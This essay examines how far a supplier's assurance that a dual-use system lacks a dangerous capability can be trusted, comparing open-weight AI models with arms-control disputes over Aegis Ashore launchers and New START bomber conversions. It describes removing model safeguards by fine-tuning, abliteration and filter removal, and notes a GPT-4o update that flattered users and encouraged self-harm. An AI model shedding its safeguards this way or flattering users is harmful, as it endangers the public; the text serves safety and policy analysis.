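# Verifying that a dual-use system lacks a dangerous capability, and how far to trust the supplier's word

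## What it means to say that a system lacks a capability

An assurance of absence is a supplier's statement that a system lacks a named capability. Suppliers usually give one for a dual-use system, which has legitimate uses but could also serve a seriously harmful one. The American company OpenAI gave one in August 2025, when it published the language models gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b for anyone to download. In *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* (2025), OpenAI reported that it had trained gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking, and that the result still fell short of o3, a model the company placed below its "High" level of biological risk.

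Much depends on claims that a system lacks a capability. In *Our position on open-weights models* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called open-weights models a public good provided they "don't have dangerous capabilities". It is hard to know when a model meets that condition.

### Weights, training and release

A language model consists mainly of a long list of numbers, its weights, which determine what output it gives for any input. During training, a computer runs the model on billions or trillions of examples, and when the model's guess is wrong, an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to bring the next guess closer. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) estimate in the *International AI Safety Report* that developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. The first stage of training alone occupies tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised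 chips for weeks or months. Capabilities form across the weights during training and are not written in by a programmer, so there is no line of code that a supplier could delete to remove a capability, or that an inspector could check to see whether the model has it.

Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller, chosen set of data. A hospital might fine-tune a general model on radiological images. People can also fine-tune a model for harmful purposes, and fine-tuning takes far less skill, money and computing than training a model from scratch.

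When a company keeps a model's weights private, customers use the model through the company's computers. The company can read the traffic, refuse customers and replace the model quickly. Anyone can download, run and change the weights of an open-weight model, so its developer loses those powers once the model is released. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI models. An April 2025 update to GPT-4o, which ran on OpenAI's own computers, flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, so OpenAI restored the previous version. It can't do that with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading more than three million times a month from the hosting site Hugging Face.

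Removing a model from a hosting site stops many casual users, but it doesn't affect copies already on private disks, whose owners can pass them on by other routes. *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), from the US government agency NTIA, gives the example of the French company Mistral AI, which released its model Mixtral 8x7b through BitTorrent, a file-sharing protocol built so that no single party controls it. A developer can also publish a corrected version of a model but cannot make anyone switch to it. Thinking Machines Lab, in *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026), accepts that release is irreversible, though it publishes open-weight models itself.

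Developers of downloadable models also cannot monitor deployments, detect patterns of abuse or trace a particular misuse back to its source, according to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026). A downloaded model runs on its user's own hardware and sends nothing back to the developer. A supplier therefore has to establish any claim about the model before release, and the claim has to hold for copies the supplier will never see.

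### Refused, suppressed and absent

Imagine three cars that nobody has ever seen go faster than 120 km/h. A roadside radar gun gives the same reading for all three. The first has a powerful engine, but its cruise control displays a refusal message when the driver asks for more speed. A driver who finds the right sequence of buttons can get past the message. The second has the same engine, but a software limiter cuts the fuel at 120 km/h whatever the driver presses. A mechanic with a laptop can delete the limiter in an afternoon. The third has a small engine, so changing the software wouldn't make it faster. It would need a bigger engine from somewhere else.

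An AI model that refuses to answer a question may still have the capability to answer it. GPT-Rosalind-6, a model for biology and drug development that OpenAI released to approved organisations on 30 October 2026, shows how much capability refusals can hide. According to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026), it has exactly the same weights as GPT-6 Astra, the company's main model, with no added training. The two differ only in the limits on what they answer and who may use them. On a test of knowledge relevant to biological risk, GPT-6 Astra refused 29.2% of the questions and GPT-Rosalind-6 refused 9.4%. When OpenAI gave no credit for refusals, GPT-6 Astra got 63.3% right and GPT-Rosalind-6 got 78.3%.

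That is a gap of 15 points between two copies of the same numbers. OpenAI also calculates a score that counts every refusal as a correct answer, to allow for abilities that safety training may hide. By that measure GPT-Rosalind-6 scored 85.0%, above the 80% that the company treats as a sign of high capability.

Some refusals come from a separate filter that companies often run to block dangerous requests or answers, not from the model. Anyone who holds the weights can run the model without the filter.

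A suppressed capability is one that the system has acquired but does not show in normal use. When asked about the dangerous subject, the model may give a poor or empty answer, as an ignorant model would, rather than decline. Developers can suppress a capability by unlearning, which is training meant to remove knowledge that a model already has, but the knowledge may remain. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes a 2023 finding by Jain and colleagues that fine-tuning typically puts a thin "wrapper" over a model's capabilities and leaves them largely unchanged. A little more fine-tuning on a related task then revives them.

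*A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) distinguishes two degrees of suppression: "concealment", where a prompt, password or other trigger recovers the knowledge without any change to the weights, and "erasure", where nothing a user types can recover it. The paper classes unlearning as erasure but notes that light fine-tuning can restore some of the knowledge, so erasure in this sense does not mean the knowledge is absent.

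Training meant to delete a capability may only hide it if the capability shares internal structure with others the developer wants to keep. *Hidden not Deleted* (2026) studies a small network trained to stop reporting one attribute of its input, B, while still reporting others, including A. The network packs many features into a smaller set of internal values, so A and B partly share the same space, and removing B's direction from that space removes A's too. Training can avoid this damage by leaving the internal representation unchanged and suppressing the output for B. If dangerous and useful knowledge overlap similarly in a large model, as seems likely in biology, a developer who wants to keep the useful knowledge has an incentive to settle for suppressing the dangerous part.

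A capability is absent if the system never acquired it, so restoring it means supplying it from outside. The obvious way to keep a model from acquiring a dangerous capability is data filtering, which removes material on the subject before the model trains on it, but filtering does not guarantee that the capability will be absent. The Chinese company Moonshot AI took cyber-related data out of the training of its open-weight model Kimi K3.1 Pro. *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (The Indian Express, 2026) reports that the model scored 81.0% on the company's internal hacking benchmark, against 90.5% for a similar version without such measures. The filtered model still beat its predecessor. Moonshot had made the model somewhat less capable of hacking, and to its credit it claimed no more than that, saying that it aimed not to push the absolute frontier of hacking capability outward.

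### Why failures prove less than successes

A single run at 160 km/h shows that the car can reach that speed, but a thousand runs at 120 km/h don't show that it can't, because the next driver may know about the buttons.

A system has a capability if it can do the task under at least one set of conditions, such as a particular wording of the request, set of tools and number of tries, and lacks it only if no such set of conditions exists. A tester can try only a finite number of these, limited to the ones the tester thought of.

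A success shows that a system has a capability only if luck or memorisation doesn't explain it. A model that guesses among four options will get about a quarter of the answers right, and a model that has memorised the test can answer correctly without having the capability. *Hidden not Deleted* applies a similar standard to recovered capabilities. It is not enough for the network to report B more often; it must report B when B is present and not when B is absent. Once a system has met this standard, it has been shown to have the capability, and no later failure can overturn that.

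A failure works by degrees. Let *p* be the probability, before the test, that the capability is there, and let *d* be the chance that the test would bring it out if it were. After a failed test the probability falls to

*p*(1 − *d*) / (1 − *pd*).

When a system fails a test for a dangerous capability, how strongly this suggests that it lacks the capability depends on *d*, the probability that the test would have exposed the capability if the system had it. For an inspector who starts at even odds, one failure lowers the probability that the system has the capability from 50% to about 17% if *d* is 80%, but only to about 44% if *d* is 20%. Nobody knows *d*, because it depends on tricks that other people may yet discover. Repeating the test helps only partly, because a long run of failures supports a statistical bound on how often the system succeeds, but only for attempts of the same sort.

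*AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) recommends reading capability results as lower bounds and keeping a safety margin above them, because prompting techniques or supporting software unknown to the testers could reveal greater capabilities. The paper also argues for testing models before the developer adds safeguards, which at least keeps testers from mistaking a refusal for a lack of capability.

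Refusal rates are a poor substitute for capability results. *FUSE* (2026), a framework for evaluating dangerous capabilities, measures knowledge, resistance to misuse and the harmfulness of answers separately and does not add them up. A model may know hazardous facts and still refuse to give them, so measuring knowledge alone overstates the risk. A model may also refuse nearly every request but give usable help in the few it answers, in which case its refusal rate makes it look safer than it is.

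### Restoration cost

Lacking a capability is a matter of degree, measured by how much work it would take to bring the capability out or add it. Casper and colleagues say that enough fine-tuning on enough data will undo the safeguards of any model, and that the most a developer can hope for is to make harmful fine-tuning sufficiently onerous. Even a model that truly lacks a capability can eventually gain it, because fine-tuning is training, and enough of it will teach the model the missing subject from scratch.

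An assurance that a system lacks a capability is therefore a claim about how much money, time, skill, data and computing it would take to give the system that capability. If the system merely refuses requests, it takes little. Steph Guerra, who leads work on AI and biotechnology at the research organisation RAND, says in RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026) that removing the safeguards from several open-weight models proved "pretty trivial and low-cost". Guerra adds that information from a model is one small step on the long way to a biological attack, so an attack may still be difficult even if the model's capability is easy to restore.

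Researchers can measure at least part of how hard it is to restore a missing capability. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) compares models made to lack knowledge of a subject in different ways, and measures how much fine-tuning each needs to match a model trained with the material throughout. A model treated with a standard unlearning method caught up within 50 steps, or 13 million tokens (word fragments) of text on the subject. A model trained on strictly filtered data needed 350 steps and 92 million tokens. Testing the two models as supplied would not reveal this sevenfold difference. *DETER* (2026) measures tamper resistance in the same way, with medicine as the withheld subject and papers from the PubMed database as the fine-tuning text.

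The number of tokens needed to restore a capability reflects only part of the effort involved. Medical papers are free to download, whereas someone trying to restore a rarer and more dangerous kind of knowledge would first have to find tens of millions of tokens about it. The largest open-weight models also take considerable equipment and expertise to fine-tune, and *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* concludes that the risk from them lies mainly with well-resourced actors. But it also notes that a maliciously fine-tuned version can spread once it exists. Other people can then download that version without repeating the work of restoring the capability.

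How difficult it should be to restore a missing capability depends on what other tools are available. If another freely available model already has the capability, people have little reason to restore it in this one. The marginal risk, meaning the risk a release adds to what is already possible with other tools, is then small even if restoring the capability is easy.

American policy adopted the underlying idea early. The definition of a dual-use foundation model in President Biden's 2023 executive order, which NTIA adopted, covered models, with or without safeguards, that exhibit dangerous capabilities or "could be easily modified to exhibit" them. It did not specify how much effort restoring a capability could take and still count as easy.

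### Covert modification

A modification is covert when the supplier does not see it and the original's documents and test results still look valid. For example, the owner of the second car might have the limiter deleted in a private garage. The registration papers would still list a top speed of 120 km/h, the manufacturer's test certificate would still be genuine, and the car would handle everyday driving exactly as before.

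*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) describes how users can copy, modify, host and redistribute a downloaded open-weight model beyond its developer's visibility, influence or intent. A supplier's safety documents describe one particular set of weights, but customers and officials know the model by its name. A tampered copy can keep that name and still answer ordinary questions as the original would. Checking the file's digital fingerprint against the original's would expose the change immediately, but only if whoever made the change handed over the file.

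People have fine-tuned thousands of the open-weight language models in circulation specifically to disable the safeguards. A version published as such misleads nobody, but an unannounced copy is a harder case for an assurance that a capability is absent. Even if the supplier was honest and its tests were sound, its statement may be true of the file it published, and an outsider may still learn nothing from it about the copy in use. Arms inspectors could count bombers, unlike unannounced copies of a model, but they had a similar problem because an owner could convert bombers and missile launchers back in a closed workshop.

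## Missile launchers and bombers said to lack a capability

For more than a decade, the United States and Russia argued over whether certain American launchers and bombers had the same capabilities as nearly identical ones. One of these arguments, over two missile-defence sites in Eastern Europe, continued after the treaty that prompted it had ended.

### Aegis Ashore and the INF Treaty

The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, and their launchers, but did not cover missiles on ships and aircraft. American warships therefore still carry the Tomahawk, a cruise missile for attacking targets on land. They fire it from the Mk 41, a set of vertical tubes that can hold several kinds of missile.

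Aegis Ashore is a land-based version of the missile-defence system on those warships and uses the same Mk 41 tubes. The first European site opened at Deveselu in Romania in May 2016, and a second, in Poland, became ready for use in July 2024. The Pentagon planned 24 tubes for each site, all holding the SM-3, an interceptor that destroys ballistic missiles in flight. Russia objected that the tubes could also hold Tomahawks.

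Brian McKeon, a senior Pentagon official, gave the American assurance in a June 2015 speech, recorded in the Atlantic Council's *Top Pentagon Official Disputes Russian Claims that Aegis Ashore Violates INF Treaty*. He conceded that Aegis Ashore "may look a lot like the system on a cruiser", but said it lacked the software, fire-control hardware and support equipment to launch a land-attack missile. The State Department repeated this list in a December 2017 fact sheet, most of which appears in DefenseMirror's *US Refutes Russian Allegations of US Noncompliance with INF Treaty* (2017). The fact sheet added that the launcher shared some structural parts with the Mk 41 on ships but was "not the same launcher", and that it had never contained or launched a banned missile.

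These statements named kinds of equipment but didn't list the individual items, so a reader in Moscow couldn't tell whether "support equipment" meant a hall full of machinery or a few cables.

The United States had the stronger argument on the text of the treaty. Article II, in the Arms Control Association's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* (1987), defines a banned launcher as a mechanism for launching a ground-launched cruise missile. Russia argued that a Tomahawk fired from Romanian soil would be ground-launched, so the tubes there were already banned launchers. The Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty*, a briefing for the US Congress, says that the definitions are somewhat circular and that the Russian reading has some logic. But it concludes that the definition probably did not cover the system unless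 someone actually launched a cruise missile from it on land.

Article VII also made a launcher's legal status depend on what had already been done with launchers of its type. If a party had tested a launcher for launching a ground-launched cruise missile, all launchers of that type counted as tested. If a launcher had contained or launched such a missile, all launchers of that type counted as launchers for it. Another paragraph exempted missiles developed and tested solely to intercept objects that are not on the earth's surface, which covered the SM-3. Lawyers could argue over this definite record of past use, but it did not show Russian commanders what the launchers in Romania could fire in the future.

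Steven Pifer, who then directed arms-control work at the Brookings Institution, found the American answers less than satisfying. At a forum in May 2016, transcribed in the Mitchell Institute's *Dealing With - and Dissuading - Russia* (2016), he said this might be the strongest of Russia's three complaints about American compliance. People in the Pentagon had told him that the difference was in the software and a missing fire-control panel. He called a software difference "awfully hard to detect" and doubted that Americans would accept such an answer from Russia. The missing panel didn't seem significant enough to him to resolve the concern either.

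Pifer suggested letting a Russian team visit a couple of times a year and choose which tubes to open, say numbers 1 and 17, to see that they held interceptors. The United States would do this only in exchange for openness about Russia's own missiles. Pifer (2018) was still recommending such visits two years later. If four of the 24 tubes held Tomahawks, opening two at random would expose at least one about 31% of the time, and four such visits would do so about 78% of the time, provided nobody moved the missiles out beforehand. The visits would show only what was in the tubes that day, so they could not confirm the United States' assertion that the launcher was unable to fire anything else.

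### The test of August 2019

The treaty lapsed on 2 August 2019, after the United States withdrew over a Russian cruise missile, the 9M729. On 18 August, the Pentagon fired a Tomahawk variant from a Mk 41 on the ground on San Nicolas Island, California. The missile hit its target after flying more than 500 kilometres, according to Willett's *US tests ground-launched missile concept previously banned under INF*. The Federation of American Scientists' *Sunday's US Missile Launch, Explained* says the Pentagon appeared from the video to have simply bolted the launcher to a semi-trailer.

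President Putin called the matter "indisputable now". A Pentagon spokesperson told Janes, a defence publisher, that the system tested was not Aegis Ashore. Another spokesman, Robert Carver, said in the Associated Press' *Putin orders Russia to respond after U.S. missile test* (2019) that making the Romanian site fire offensive weapons would take "industrial-level construction", with software changes and major new equipment.

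The test showed that a Mk 41 can fire a Tomahawk from land once it has the right equipment. It also showed that the equipment was not exotic. American officials had announced the test only in March, and the Federation of American Scientists saw no difficult engineering in firing an existing missile from an existing launcher.

The test did not show that the launchers at Deveselu, in Romania, could also fire Tomahawks. The launcher on the trailer presumably had the software and fire-control hardware that the United States said were missing at Deveselu, so its success is no evidence that Deveselu had them. The test also did not measure how long a conversion there would take. In a statement in Interfax's *U.S. missile test gives irrefutable evidence Americans violated INF Treaty*, Putin said the Americans had denied that ground-based Mk 41 launchers could fire Tomahawks. The test refuted that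 denial, but not the narrower claim in the State Department's fact sheet, which was about Aegis Ashore as installed.

If the Pentagon had carried out the test three weeks earlier, Article VII would have treated every launcher of that type as having been tested. The legal dispute would then have been about whether the launcher in Romania was of the same type as the one on the trailer. The State Department had already taken the position that it was "not the same launcher".

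Outside experts disagreed about how much work a conversion would take. Theodore Postol, a professor emeritus at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argued in The Nation's *Is Russia Solely to Blame for Violations of the INF Treaty?* that the necessary changes were "relatively simple". Postol (2019), in *Russia May Have Violated the INF Treaty*, likened the American claim to arguing that a workstation computer cannot read flash drives. Carver and Postol agree that conversion was possible, but neither gave a parts list or a number of days. Carver's "major equipment installation" also seems hard to reconcile with the single panel that Pifer had heard about three years before. Both descriptions may be accurate, but Russia had no way to check.

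Since then the United States has made the combination of Tomahawks and land-based Mk 41 launchers routine. Liang (2025), in *Russia Cancels Intermediate-Range Missile Moratorium*, describes two land-based systems, the Army's Typhon and the Navy's containerised Mk-70, that use variants of the Mk 41 and can fire Tomahawks by design. These systems are not evidence of what is installed in Romania. But American engineers now know how to build a working Tomahawk launcher on land from Mk 41 parts, so any 2015 estimate of how hard conversion would be is probably too high today.

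### Offers to inspect

The two governments proposed different inspections at different times. In Geneva in January 2019, according to press reports cited by the Congressional Research Service, Russia offered to display the 9M729 and demonstrate that it could not fly to the banned ranges if the United States would demonstrate that the launchers in Romania could not be converted to fire cruise missiles. The United States refused. Andrea Thompson, the American undersecretary of state for arms control, objected that inspecting the missile would not let the United States confirm its range.

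Thompson had a point, because looking at a missile on a stand couldn't establish that it lacked a long range. American intelligence had inferred the range from years of flight tests. Russia had flown the missile well over 500 kilometres from a fixed launcher, which the treaty allowed for a missile meant for ships or aircraft, and then less than 500 kilometres from a mobile launcher. Neither kind of test alone proved a violation. But the same objection applies to the launchers, because looking at a tube couldn't easily establish that it was unable to fire a Tomahawk. Each government eventually demanded that the other destroy the disputed hardware. In February 2019, RFE/RL reported Russia's demand that the United States destroy the launchers in Romania.

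In October 2020, Liang writes, Putin proposed another exchange. Inspectors would confirm that there were no 9M729s in Kaliningrad, a Russian territory between Poland and Lithuania, and that the Aegis Ashore launchers could not fire offensive missiles. In December 2021, Russia sent the United States and NATO a wider set of security demands. According to the Arms Control Association's *Russia, U.S., NATO Security Proposals* (2022), the American reply of 26 January 2022 offered to discuss measures to confirm that there were no Tomahawks at the Romanian and Polish sites. Russia would have to accept similar measures at two missile bases chosen by the United States. The offer also depended on Romania and Poland, according to *The U.S. and NATO Deliver Written Responses to Russia's Security Demands*, by the Polish research institute PISM. PISM took the measures to mean inspections.

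Putin had asked for proof that the launchers could not fire offensive missiles, while the United States offered proof that there were no Tomahawks at the sites. The offer might have been enough to start with, but Russia invaded Ukraine the following month, and the United States withdrew from the talks in which the two sides might have settled the details.

Better access might not have ended the dispute. The Federation of American Scientists suspected that no amount of transparency would have satisfied Putin, who seemed to object to any American missile defences in Europe. But without any access, Russia had only an American promise, which even a friendly Russian government would have found hard to rely on.

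### Bombers and submarine tubes under New START

New START, a treaty in force from 2011 to February 2026, limited American and Russian long-range nuclear forces. Either side could take a bomber or launch tube out of the count by making it incapable of using nuclear weapons, in a way that the other side could confirm. The United States did this with the B-52H bomber, the B-1B bomber and the launch tubes for the Trident submarine missile. Russia later complained about the B-52H and the Trident tubes, but not the B-1B.

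The United States ended the B-1B's nuclear role in 1994, but the original START treaty still counted the aircraft as a nuclear bomber because it could carry nuclear weapons. According to Air Force Global Strike Command, the Air Force made two changes between November 2007 and March 2011. Workers welded a metal sleeve into the rear attachment point of each set of fittings for external pylons, so the pylons for nuclear cruise missiles no longer fitted. They also removed two cable connectors in each weapons bay that served only nuclear weapons, so the signal that readies a nuclear weapon for use could not reach it. *START Lanced the B-1's Nukes* (2017) cites an Air Force avionics manager as saying that workers also destroyed the pylons.

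An inspector can check a sleeve in a hole by looking at it. Under the *START Treaty Annex 4 to the Inspection Protocol*, the leader of a visiting team could choose a bomber and a pylon and have the hosts remove the pylon. Inspectors had no right to look at parts of the interior unrelated to the features that the treaty specified, so the hosts could protect other secrets. The treaty did not define "process equivalent to welding", so the U.S. Department of Defense published clarifications of how workers had fixed the covers over most of the B-1's pylon fittings, including the metal epoxy they used. The same statement recorded that the bomber's weapons bay was too small for a long-range nuclear cruise missile.

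After New START came into force, the Air Force held a special exhibition to show Russian inspectors that the B-1B could no longer use nuclear weapons. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that each side also carried out 18 inspections in the treaty's first year, the maximum allowed.

Even the B-1B conversion was less permanent than it looked. *START Lanced the B-1's Nukes* (2017) reports officials saying that the aircraft would never be nuclear-capable again. *Air Force Funds New External Pylons for B-1* reports that the Air Force now wants to reopen the external attachment points for conventional weapons, and Boeing's *New B-1 carriage design opens the door to more missions* (2026) describes a new pylon that uses six of them. This would undo one of the two changes. Wolfe (2026) already raises the possibility of a nuclear role, though restoring one would still require putting back the arming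 connections. An outsider who had relied mainly on the sleeves would need to start checking those connections.

The B-52H conversion was harder to verify. The Air Force converted 41 of these bombers between 2015 and early 2017. On 5 February 2018 Russia formally told the United States that it could not confirm they were no longer able to carry nuclear weapons. *After New START* (Scappatura and Tanter, 2026) traces the complaint to electronic equipment in the weapons bay. The treaty's inspectors could follow the conversion procedure, but they had no means of assessing how this equipment worked and could not confirm that the conversion was irreversible.

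The B-52 conversion was reversible, and the United States did not intend it to be permanent. Mark Gunzinger, a former B-52 pilot quoted by Scappatura and Tanter, called it "a hedge against future uncertainty". The Air Force has estimated that restoring about 30 of the bombers would cost $4.5 million, or roughly $150,000 each, and an official in its B-52 programme called the work "relatively easy". In December 2024 President Biden signed a law that authorises the Air Force to restore the bombers once New START is no longer in force. The treaty ended in February 2026, but the law leaves the decision to the administration.

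Russia had a similar complaint about 56 Trident tubes, four on each of 14 submarines. *Russia Claims US Violating Treaty Over 'Unverified' B-52 Bombers, Missiles* (2019) reports on an unsigned letter to American lawmakers that listed the tubes with the B-52Hs as conversions Russia could not verify. The Navy had reportedly removed the gas generators that push a missile from its tube and bolted the covers shut. Both steps are reversible. The treaty also allowed a more drastic method, making the tube too short or too narrow for any missile, but did not require it. The United States answered that nothing in the treaty required a conversion to be permanent, and that Russia could keep inspecting the tubes while the treaty lasted.

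### Four questions

Politics played a part, since Russia pressed its complaints hardest while the United States was accusing it of cheating. But four factors explain much of why some of these assurances were more convincing than others: what exactly is missing, how long it would take to restore, whether anyone would see it being restored, and who may inspect the system.

In its account of the B-1B, the United States named specific parts and their locations. Earlier arms-control agreements often required "functionally related observable differences", meaning visible differences that affect what a system can do, such as a sleeve that keeps a pylon from fitting. Different paint would not qualify because it has no effect on function, and missing software would not qualify because nobody can see that it is missing. The INF Treaty contained no such requirement for the land-based Mk 41, as the Congressional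 Research Service points out, so the United States was left describing differences that Russia could not observe.

Refit time matters mainly relative to how soon the other side would notice and respond. If refitting Deveselu took a year, Russia could adapt its forces in the meantime, but a weekend refit would give it no warning. The United States never published an estimate for Deveselu. The eventual B-52H estimate supported Russia's complaint, because a repair at $150,000 per aircraft is a small obstacle for an air force.

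Satellite pictures of a fixed site would probably show construction on the scale Carver described, but they would not show a software update or technicians rewiring a bomber inside a hangar. Russia's best protection against a quick, hidden change was therefore to send inspectors, which it had the right to do for the New START systems but not for Aegis Ashore.

However, inspection rights can lapse. New START inspections stopped during the Covid-19 pandemic, Russia suspended its participation in the treaty in February 2023, and the treaty expired three years later. The American answer about the Trident tubes, that Russia could always inspect them, stopped being true well before the treaty expired. A welded sleeve still blocks a pylon after inspections end.

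### Launchers and model weights

The comparison with AI models works best for the first two questions. A launcher that lacks only software is much like a model with a suppressed capability, because most of what it needs is already there and a small addition would restore the capability. The B-1B's weapons bay is closer to an absent capability. It is too short for a cruise missile, and fixing that means rebuilding part of the aircraft, not changing software. In both fields, the assurance is worth more when the missing part is large and hard to replace.

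An outsider can open a launch tube and find an interceptor, or ask a model a dangerous question and get a poor answer, but neither result shows what the system could do after a modification. Estimates of how much work it would take to restore a capability can also go out of date in both fields. Typhon made a land-based Tomahawk launcher a standard product, and a published fine-tuning method can likewise turn a research project into a routine job.

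The comparison fails on the last two questions. Deveselu is one building complex at a known address. The United States converted 41 bombers and 56 launch tubes, and Russia could list every one of them. Copies of a model's weights are many, small and in unknown places. Pifer's scheme of opening two tubes in 24 works because it draws on a complete list of tubes. Nobody has such a list for the copies of a model, so inspecting some of them provides no information about the others.

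The two cases also differ in who would restore the capability. Russia worried that the American government would break its own assurance. That government had signed a treaty, had a reputation to lose and could admit inspectors. When a developer releases a model's weights, whoever modifies the model is likely to be someone the developer has never met, so even a sincere developer cannot promise what that person will do.

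A converted launcher is also useless without a Tomahawk, which governments keep under guard, while the computing power and data needed to restore a model's capability are mostly easier to get. Converting one bomber leaves the other forty as they were, but copies of a modified model can spread.

Open-weight models do have one advantage over missile launchers, which is that anyone can take an exact copy and measure how long it takes to add the missing capability. Testers need no permission from a host country, and if they spoil the copy they can start again with a fresh one. Russia could not take a launcher home from Romania and time how long its best engineers needed to make it fire a Tomahawk.

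## Stating the claim so that it can be tested

Someone who has downloaded a model can time how long it takes to restore a missing capability, but first has to decide what counts as restoring it. The claim "This model lacks offensive hacking capability" is too vague to test because it doesn't specify which kind of hacking, how often the model has to fail, or whether a teenager or a government laboratory is trying to use it. A supplier could defend the claim against almost any result by saying that the tester had tried the wrong thing.

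A test could refute a claim like this one:

> Until the end of 2027, a team of five experienced machine-learning engineers with $100,000 of computing, free to change the weights of model M and to use any public data and software, will not get the model to break into more than 30 of these 100 programs within three attempts per program.

The figures are invented. But an outsider with five engineers and $100,000 could find out whether the claim was false.

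### The parts of the claim

Hacking includes finding a flaw in a program, writing an exploit (code that uses the flaw to take control) and carrying a break-in through a whole network. A claim has to name one of these tasks. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, says the ExploitBench test measures whether a model can develop a complete exploit for a flaw the tester supplies. A model that scores poorly on it may still be able to find flaws.

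Tests of similar tasks can also give very different scores. Kimi K3.1 Pro, the open-weight model that Moonshot AI trained without hacking data, scored 74.7% on ExploitBench but 20.7% on ExploitGym. Both scores are from Moonshot's results table, which appears in *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜* on the Chinese technology news site IT之家. A supplier that can choose the test after seeing the results can make the same model look strong or weak.

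The claim's level of success should specify how many attempts the model gets. If a model succeeds in 40% of single attempts, and the attempts are independent, it will succeed at least once in three attempts 78% of the time. The higher figure matters for an attacker who can retry easily and can tell when an attempt has worked. In laboratory biology, where a failed attempt can take weeks, the lower figure may be closer to the real risk.

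A claim should also list the changes a user may make to the model. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, which the social enterprise Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI published in September 2026, names several besides fine-tuning. Users can prune a model by deleting some of its weights, merge it with another model, or steer it by altering its internal values while it runs. A supplier that has tried only fine-tuning should limit its claim to fine-tuning.

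The budget should cover data and tools as well as computing. A model that never learned a subject may still be able to use a document about it if provided with one, as the framework points out for models trained on filtered data. The claim should therefore specify whether the user may give the model reference material, web search or software for running commands.

The claim also needs an end date, because even if a model's weights stay the same, restoring a capability gets easier as other people improve fine-tuning methods and the tools used with the model. The framework calls for developers to test again after any material change to the training data, training methods, architecture, tools or form of release. Developers can't recall the copies of an open-weight model when their assurance expires. If a developer can vouch for such a model only until next summer, it has to decide before release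 whether it can accept what people might do with the model after that.

### Who is trying

The framework divides the people who might misuse an open-weight model into four tiers:

- Ordinary users don't change the weights. They rely on ready-made tools and published jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's refusals.
- Skilled developers have a single server and use public tools for editing and fine-tuning models. One such tool is LoRA, a cheap method that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones alone.
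- Professional teams can fine-tune the whole model and build software that lets it work as an agent, carrying out long tasks by itself.
- Well-resourced actors have technical expertise, private data, and money and computing comparable to those of a developer's own team.

Making a separate claim for each tier, for example that professional teams can restore the capability but ordinary users can't, doesn't work for an open-weight model. According to the framework, ordinary users can download a version that a professional team has already modified. If a team spends $50,000 on restoring a capability and a thousand people download the new version, the cost averages $50 per download, none of which the downloaders have to pay.

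People already share modified models in this way. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that a search for "abliterated" on Hugging Face finds more than 8,000 models. Abliteration edits a model so that it stops refusing requests. Peter Garraghan, founder of the security company Mindgard, told CBS News that every open-weight model has an abliterated version.

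This is good evidence that people share models without refusals, which are cheap to make, but weaker evidence that they would share models with capabilities that are expensive to restore. A criminal group or an intelligence service that had paid for the work might prefer to keep the result to itself. But a supplier can't rely on that, because it takes only one team sharing its model to make the capability available to others.

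The size of a model limits this sharing somewhat. IT之家 puts the weights of K3.1 Pro at about 5.6 terabytes, or 1.4 terabytes when heavily compressed, which is far too much for a consumer graphics card. An ordinary user couldn't run a modified copy at home, but could use one that somebody else hosted.

At the top tier, suppliers can almost never assure others that a capability is absent, because an actor with a developer's resources can teach a model nearly anything, and could probably train its own instead. Under the framework, developers should still assess an open-weight model by what a well-resourced actor could extract from it. That is sensible to measure, but few suppliers could promise that such an actor would extract nothing dangerous. A supplier can more usefully state the highest tier it has imitated in its tests and what that tier achieved. It should also state how much the first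 team would have to spend to restore the capability, and how much the next person would have to spend to use that team's version.

### Absolute and marginal claims

The claim about model M is absolute, because its limit of 30 programs is fixed regardless of what other models can do. A marginal claim is only that the model adds nothing to what people can already do with other tools. The supplier could make the claim about M marginal by replacing "more than 30" with "more than the same team gets from model N, which anyone can already download".

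A tester needs only the model and a list of tasks to check an absolute claim, and a competitor's next release can't change the result. But useful and dangerous skills overlap. A model that is good at ordinary programming will usually be fairly good at writing exploits, so a limit low enough to reassure people may rule out every useful model.

The argument for marginal claims is that holding back a model does little good if it is no more dangerous than those already on the internet. But according to the framework, most current evaluations don't systematically compare models with such alternatives, so suppliers often have little evidence for their marginal claims.

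A public dispute in July 2026 touched on both kinds of claim. Moonshot's earlier model, Kimi K3, had come close to the best American models at a fraction of the cost, and the Trump administration was considering action against open models, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). Lichtenberg (2026) reported that 25 companies, including Nvidia, Microsoft and Palantir, published an open letter against restrictions on 24 July. CBS News puts the number of signatories at more than 70, and Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, gives 235 by 2 August, including OpenAI, a late signatory.

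In the letter, which Microsoft (2026) published, the companies concede that open weights carry "real and distinct risks" and that modified versions are difficult to trace or reverse. Their main security argument is that attackers already use advanced AI, so defenders need models of comparable capability to detect and respond to attacks.

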